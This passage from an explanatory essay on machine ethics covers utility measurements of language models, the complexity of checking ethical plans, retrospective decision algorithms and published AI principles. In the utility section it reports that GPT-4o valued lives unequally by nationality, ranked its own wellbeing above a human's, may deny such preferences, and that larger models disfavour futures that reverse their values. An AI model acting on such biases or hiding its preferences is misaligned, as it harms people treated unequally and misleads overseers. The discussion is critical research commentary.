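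An agent like this resembles Professor Procrastinate, because it can't rely on itself to carry out its present plan. But the experiment was about money, and people have reasons to discount money that don't apply to pain, so we can't infer from GPT-4o's answers how it would weigh Ada's pain next month against her pain today.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most striking results concern how models weigh different people. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number N of lives or other goods in an outcome and fitted the curve

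$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

for each group X. They then calculated how many lives in one group had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

No plausible moral theory supports these exchange rates, and they are a good reason not to use a model's own utilities to allocate medical care. However, a large exchange rate doesn't require a strong preference. If two groups have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is

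$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}.$$

In an invented example with a slope of 0.2, a utility difference of only 0.46 gives an exchange rate of about ten. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, a model with that difference would choose one Japanese life over one American life in about 68% of comparisons. It would also choose ten American lives over one American life only 68% of the time. Its main fault would then be that it barely responds to the number of lives, which would turn a modest national bias into a large exchange rate. A report of the exchange rate should therefore include the slope and the original choices.

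Answers that fit a logarithmic curve also conflict with the usual utilitarian sum, in which every life has equal weight and total utility rises in a straight line. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100, so each additional life adds less.

The wording of the question may have affected the result. The prompt described the options as observations and asked which *implied* state of the world the model would prefer. News that doctors have saved ten people in some country also implies that ten people there were in danger, so a model could give different answers for two countries because it infers different facts about them. Researchers could separate this effect from a difference in moral weight by specifying that everything else is the same, or by making the model choose whom to rescue. The choice of baseline matters here as much as it does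 in definitions of harm.

### Replacing the measured values

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, which they attribute mainly to overlapping training data. Because the models may all have learned the same mistake, their agreement is weak evidence that their values are right. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their stronger preferences would be reversed. Anything with stable preferences would be expected to do this, since a future agent with opposite preferences would tend to bring about states that the present one ranks lower. The researchers note that the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

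As a remedy, "Utility Engineering" proposes changing the utilities themselves. In the paper's experiment, training a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with citizen profiles drawn from United States census data, reduced the model's political bias, and the effect generalised to new scenarios.

The experiment is evidence that training can move a model's answers towards a chosen target, but not that the target was a good one. The citizens were simulated, so the result depends on how accurately the simulation represents people with those profiles. An assembly of Americans also leaves out most of the people whose lives appeared in the exchange rates. A real assembly might correct some of the simulation's errors, but someone would still have to decide who belongs in it and how to combine their preferences.

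## Can an agent compute a verdict in time and under uncertainty?

Most agents in those experiments chose among a few moves. A care robot that plans a whole shift has far more options and must finish its calculation while the answer is still useful.

### The cost of checking a plan

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, usually in the worst case. Lindner and colleagues apply it to their rules for judging plans. They ask how hard it is to decide whether a rule permits a finished plan, given a description of the situation, the available actions and the utilities.

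The deontological rule takes the least computation to apply. It permits a plan if no action in it is bad in itself, so the robot only has to look up each action's number once. This check takes *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Computer scientists usually call such problems tractable.

The do-no-harm rule permits a plan only if any harm at the end would still be there whichever steps the robot left out. A plan with n steps has 2ⁿ possible combinations of steps to leave out. At a million combinations a second, checking them all takes about one second for 20 steps, almost 13 days for 40, and more than 36,000 years for 60.

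Once someone has found the right steps to leave out, it is much easier to confirm that a plan breaks the rule, because anyone can run the shortened plan and see that the harm is gone. Problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof like this form the class *co-NP*. Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm check is *co-NP-complete*, meaning it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a plan in which each early step makes one statement true and leaving that step out makes the statement false. The harm can disappear only if the resulting combination of true and false statements solves the puzzle. A fast check would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

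The *principle of double effect* allows some harm as a side effect of pursuing a good goal. Most of its conditions are quick to check: no action is bad in itself, at least one goal is good, no goal is bad, and the final state has a positive total value. The remaining condition, that the harm is not a means to the goal, is harder to check. Testing it can require deleting the harmful effect from every combination of steps, so this check is co-NP-complete too.

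A plan satisfies the utilitarian rule if its final state has the highest value the robot could have reached. Thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to describe about a billion states. To prove that a plan is wrong, one must show that a better state exists and that the robot could have reached it. The shortest route to that state may be extremely long, so there may be no short proof even that a plan is wrong. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

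The search doesn't need much memory, though, because it never has to store a whole route. Problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, form the class *PSPACE*. The utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. To illustrate the proof, suppose making Ada tea and bringing Ben his wheelchair are each worth 1. The wheelchair is at the back of a crammed storeroom, and the robot can get it out only by moving the boxes in the right order. A plan to make tea and do nothing else is permissible only if no order of moves gets the wheelchair out. Since any planning problem could replace the storeroom puzzle, checking the plan is at least as hard as planning in general.

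| Rule | What the check may have to consider | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Each action in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | Every selection of steps to leave out | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Every selection of harmful effects to delete | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | Every state the robot could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | Every plan that might avoid one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |

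These results are less damaging to utilitarianism than they may seem. Finding a plan that reaches a goal is already PSPACE-complete in this kind of model, yet robots still make plans. The utilitarian check is still harder in practice, because a planner can stop at the first plan that works, while the check has to establish that no better plan exists.

### What worst cases leave out

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) extends this analysis to many other moral problems. Stenseke first imagines an agent with an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan. With four possible actions, each usable once, the agent has to ask about 15 combinations, or 64 if order matters. With ten actions, those numbers rise to 1,023 and 9,864,100.

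Real agents have no oracle and must estimate what their actions will cause. A common tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as the logic puzzles above. Approximating them with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. If the agent can't observe the whole state and has no time limit on its task, finding the best policy is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

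Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Miles Brundage reached a similar conclusion less formally in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014). Stenseke's conclusion is correct if a perfect machine must find the best answer to every problem of these kinds. But a care robot only has to deal with the problems that come up in a care home, and we can learn little about those from worst-case results.

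An agent's problems may be small enough to solve quickly. Evaluating 64 plans takes almost no time, even if the same method would be too slow with 60 actions. The problems may also have a structure that reduces the computation. If 50 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the calculation takes about 50 × 2² = 200 steps, although the variables have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations. Conversely, a problem that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of size n formally counts as tractable but takes too long to solve in practice.

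Simplifying is risky because the real causes may not form a chain. And if the best plan is worth 100 but a fast, approximate method guarantees only 50, someone has to decide whether 50 is morally acceptable. It may be for tea rounds, but it is much harder to accept if the shortfall means that somebody dies.

### Looking back from every outcome

Even an agent with unlimited computing power must decide how to weigh uncertain outcomes. Maximising expected utility averages their utilities, weighted by probability. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson instead proposed *hypothetical retrospection*, in which the agent imagines looking back from the end of each possible course of events and seeks an action it could defend from all of them, given what it knew when it chose.

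In one of Hansson's examples, someone can take an apple or toss a coin that wins her a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. If she loses the toss, she can still say that an even chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has no comparable defence for giving up that chance, so she should toss the coin.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns this into an algorithm. For every outcome of every action, the algorithm forms an argument that the action was right. An outcome of another action attacks this argument if it is better under some moral theory and the other action was at least as good a choice in advance. Because of the second condition, losing the toss does not by itself make a good choice wrong. An action's *acceptability* is the total probability of its outcomes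 whose arguments are not attacked, and the algorithm chooses the action with the highest acceptability.

Kolker and colleagues use ranked *utility classes* to avoid having to say how many apples a holiday is worth. Any gain in a higher class outweighs any amount of gain in a lower one. If holidays are in the first class and apples in the second, no number of apples can make up for the loss of a holiday. The algorithm compares two outcomes in the highest class where they differ. The worse outcome is not attacked if its action had the higher expected utility in that class or any class above it.

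The test case is a university library system. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system notices that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending it would use their data without permission. The student will read a recommended book with probability 0.6, and passes with probability 0.7 after reading it and 0.3 otherwise. A recommendation raises the probability of passing from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. There is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out their data was used.

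| What counts | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of not recommending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Discovery also costs 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Discovery costs 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Don't recommend |

The retrospective algorithm and expected utility maximisation both make these choices. Apart from ties, they always agree when there is one utilitarian theory and one utility class. The action with the highest expected utility is never open to attack, because no other action was as good a choice in advance. An attack on any other action always succeeds, because that action has at least one outcome at or below its own expected utility, and the best action has at least one at or above its higher expected utility. In this case, retrospection gives a way to explain the decision but doesn't change it.

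The methods can differ once there are several classes. Suppose the choice is between a one-in-a-million chance of the holiday and an apple every day for life. The algorithm selects the chance of the holiday because the holiday is in the higher class. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also arose when the care robot ranked promises above all other values.

Expected utility goes wrong in the opposite direction if the designer adds up small goods without limit, because enough apples will then outweigh any holiday. But expected utility also allows the designer to limit their total value. If a holiday is worth 1 and the total value of apples can approach but never exceed 0.4, an agent will prefer an even chance of the holiday to any number of apples, but will prefer enough apples to a one-in-a-million chance of the holiday. This seems better than either alternative, although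 someone still has to choose the limit.

### A planner for several moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends retrospection from single actions to policies. Each moral theory has its own way of evaluating a policy. A utilitarian theory may score a policy with a number, while an absolute ban on stealing records only whether a theft could occur. The designer can rank the theories or treat them as equal. A theory can't be used to attack a policy that a higher-ranked theory prefers.

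The planner has four stages:

1. It explores the states the agent could reach and works backward to estimate how each theory would judge the available policies.
2. It discards a policy if another is at least as good by every theory and better by one. It can also discard policies that exceed a budget for ordinary costs.
3. It lists every history that each remaining policy could produce, with its probability.
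4. It compares these histories by retrospection and chooses the policy with the lowest *non-acceptability*, the probability of ending in a history that is open to attack. If several theories attack a history, it counts once for each. Ordinary costs break ties.

The test case is a dilemma about whether to steal insulin. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In the simpler version, a delivery is due in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals Carla's insulin at once, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

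With a utility of −10 for each death, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting −8.4. If we compare only these two policies by the utilitarian theory, the non-acceptability of stealing is 0 and that of waiting is 0.84, the probability that Hal dies. If we add an absolute ban on stealing and rank it equally with the utilitarian theory, every history that includes the theft is open to attack, so the non-acceptability of stealing rises to 1. Waiting stays at 0.84 and is now the more acceptable policy, although it gives Hal a 0.16 chance of survival instead of 0.75.

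This verdict doesn't depend on how bad death is, because the scores measure only the probability of a justified complaint. They would be the same if each death counted −10,000. Expected utility with a penalty for theft would account for the size of the loss. The designer could also fix this case by ranking lives above the ban, but the planner would then accept any theft that made a death even slightly less likely.

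The main experiment divides 200 minutes into ten-minute steps. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin, and Carla has a 0.1 chance at each step after losing hers. Hal may be arrested on the way, and he can leave money for Carla. Separate theories represent his interests and hers.

| Theories | Policy chosen | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 | 52.2 |
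| Carla ranked first | Wait | 0 | 53.0 |
| Hal ranked first | Steal | 0 | 66.4 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 | 70.2 |
| Hal and a rule allowing theft with compensation, both ranked above Carla | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 77.0 |

This time the ban doesn't prevent the theft. It raises the non-acceptability by 0.128, which equals the chance that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). The ban probably fails because Hal usually dies before he can steal anything, so few histories contain a theft.

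Kolker and colleagues say that stealing matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. These probabilities make that less obvious. If Carla has to survive 18 steps without insulin, her chance of dying is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, so the theft nearly exchanges her life for his. In the paper, stealing raises Hal's expected utility by about 1.28 and lowers Carla's by about 1.10, so giving her life about 17% more weight than his would reverse a utilitarian's verdict.

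The times are averages of five runs on a 2020 laptop, and they show that the method is fast enough for a problem of this size. The problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner explored 84% of them when no budget applied. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory needed to grow exponentially. For instance, if each step has two possible outcomes, a 20-step policy can have about a million histories. They recommend the planner for small problems that need closer ethical scrutiny.

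### Where the inputs come from

Even a planner that takes 52 milliseconds can depend on a guessed number. Lindner and colleagues leave the modeller to assign a moral value to each fact and action. The 2025 planner relies on stakeholders, such as owners, regulators and the people affected, to approve the moral theories. The 2023 algorithm also requires someone to list possible outcomes.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the library's decision. If passing is worth 1, the system stops recommending the book once the harm from discovery exceeds 4.8. At a harm of 5, the system recommends the book again if the probability of passing after reading it rises from 0.70 to 0.72, or if the probability of discovery falls from 0.05 to 0.047. Nobody could estimate these values that precisely for an individual student on a particular evening.

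The 2023 algorithm also accepts probabilities expressed in words, using the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent's scale, on which "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points. If it is "probable" that the student passes after reading the book, the probability could be anywhere from 63% to 87%. At a discovery cost of 5, the verdict depends on where in that range the probability falls, which would be hidden if "probable" were treated as exactly 75%.

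Even a correct number can have the wrong unit. If Carla's 0.1 chance of dying were per hour instead of per ten minutes, her risk over three hours would be about 27%. The list of states can also be incomplete. If the library's designer forgot to include the possibility that other students find out, no cost of discovery would be high enough to stop the recommendation.

Some inputs can be learned from data. A standard result in learning theory says that if one of H candidate rules is correct, about

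$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{H}{\delta}$$

random examples are enough. After that many, a rule that fits all of them will have an error rate of at most ε, except with probability δ. To choose among 1,000 rules for predicting when Ben will get up, with an error rate of at most 5% and 99% confidence, the robot needs about 230 examples. But this works only if the correct rule is among the 1,000 and Ben's habits don't change. The robot also can't learn how often he falls by letting him fall 230 times.

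The robot can't learn from data which outcomes are good unless someone has already labelled the examples. Stenseke, quoting the philosopher Karl Popper, emphasises that the builders of a learning machine have to decide in advance what counts as similar and what is relevant. Other objections to the inputs concern the moral theory itself, so better probability estimates would not answer them. Kolker and colleagues cite Brundage's survey of complaints that consequentialism neglects commitments to friends and family, favours majorities over minorities, and demands too much of individuals.

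A designer can at least test how much each input would have to change to alter the verdict. If the verdict changes within the range of reasonable estimates, the robot should treat the case as unresolved and either ask a person or choose an action that is acceptable across the whole range. There may be no such action in the insulin case.

### Calculating in advance

A utilitarian can reply that utility is only the criterion of rightness, and that agents should normally follow rules. The philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the *intuitive* level, people follow simple principles they have learned. At the *critical* level, they work out which principles to have and what to do when principles conflict. Real people think at both levels, unlike an "archangel" with unlimited powers, who could always think critically, or a "prole", who would have to rely on intuition.

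This suits machines quite well, because a designer could spend weeks beforehand simulating shifts to find out which simple rules lead to the best results, and the robot could then apply those rules in milliseconds.

Stenseke points out that such rules may survive only because they have worked well enough so far, perhaps without anyone comparing them with better alternatives. The robot also has to decide when to calculate instead of following a rule. Suppose a rule is wrong in 10% of cases, each mistake loses 10 units of utility, and the delay from calculating the right answer loses 2. Following the rule then loses 1 unit on average, so the robot shouldn't calculate. But it has to know the error rate for this kind of case, and finding that out may take as long as the calculation.

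A machine that can calculate will sometimes conclude that breaking a rule would be better. Suppose breaking the rule really is better in 10 out of 1,000 cases, and the machine's calculation is right 95% of the time, whether or not the case is an exception. On average, it will detect 9.5 of the 10 real exceptions but also wrongly find an exception in 49.5 of the other 990 cases, so only about 16% of the exceptions it finds are real. It should therefore usually keep to the rule even when it calculates that breaking it would be better, unless missing a real exception is more than about five times as bad as breaking the rule by mistake.

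According to Stenseke's *Moral Tractability Thesis*, a moral theory meant to guide an agent should require only calculations the agent can carry out. A defender of a two-level theory can accept this requirement for the rules the agent follows and exempt the criterion for judging those rules. But whoever chooses the rules must then use the criterion, and that person also has limited time and information.

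### Principles for language models

AI laboratories also write down principles in advance, although nobody can list all the states in which a language model might have to act. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes values, explains the reasons for them, and mostly relies on the model's judgement to weigh them. It contains no utility function, but it does include a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone create biological weapons, which the model must not weigh against other considerations.

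These constraints limit the model's own actions and don't require it to stop other people, so it can always satisfy all of them by refusing. The do-no-harm rule similarly always permits an empty plan. An Asimovian constraint would require the model to search for ways to prevent every attack, so refusing could violate it.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more heavily on ranking. Its "chain of command" places OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Lower-ranking instructions can change some defaults but can't override the strictest rules. An agent can therefore settle many conflicts by checking who gave an instruction, without forecasting the consequences.

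In Hare's terms, much of the critical thinking behind both documents happens before the model meets a particular case. But applying a written principle can still require a difficult forecast. To know whether an answer about chemistry would help someone build a weapon, the model has to estimate what a stranger already knows and intends. A planner can prove that a plan satisfies a formal rule in its model of the world. For a principle in ordinary language, someone must first translate it into states and actions, and the translation may leave out some of the principle's intended meaning.
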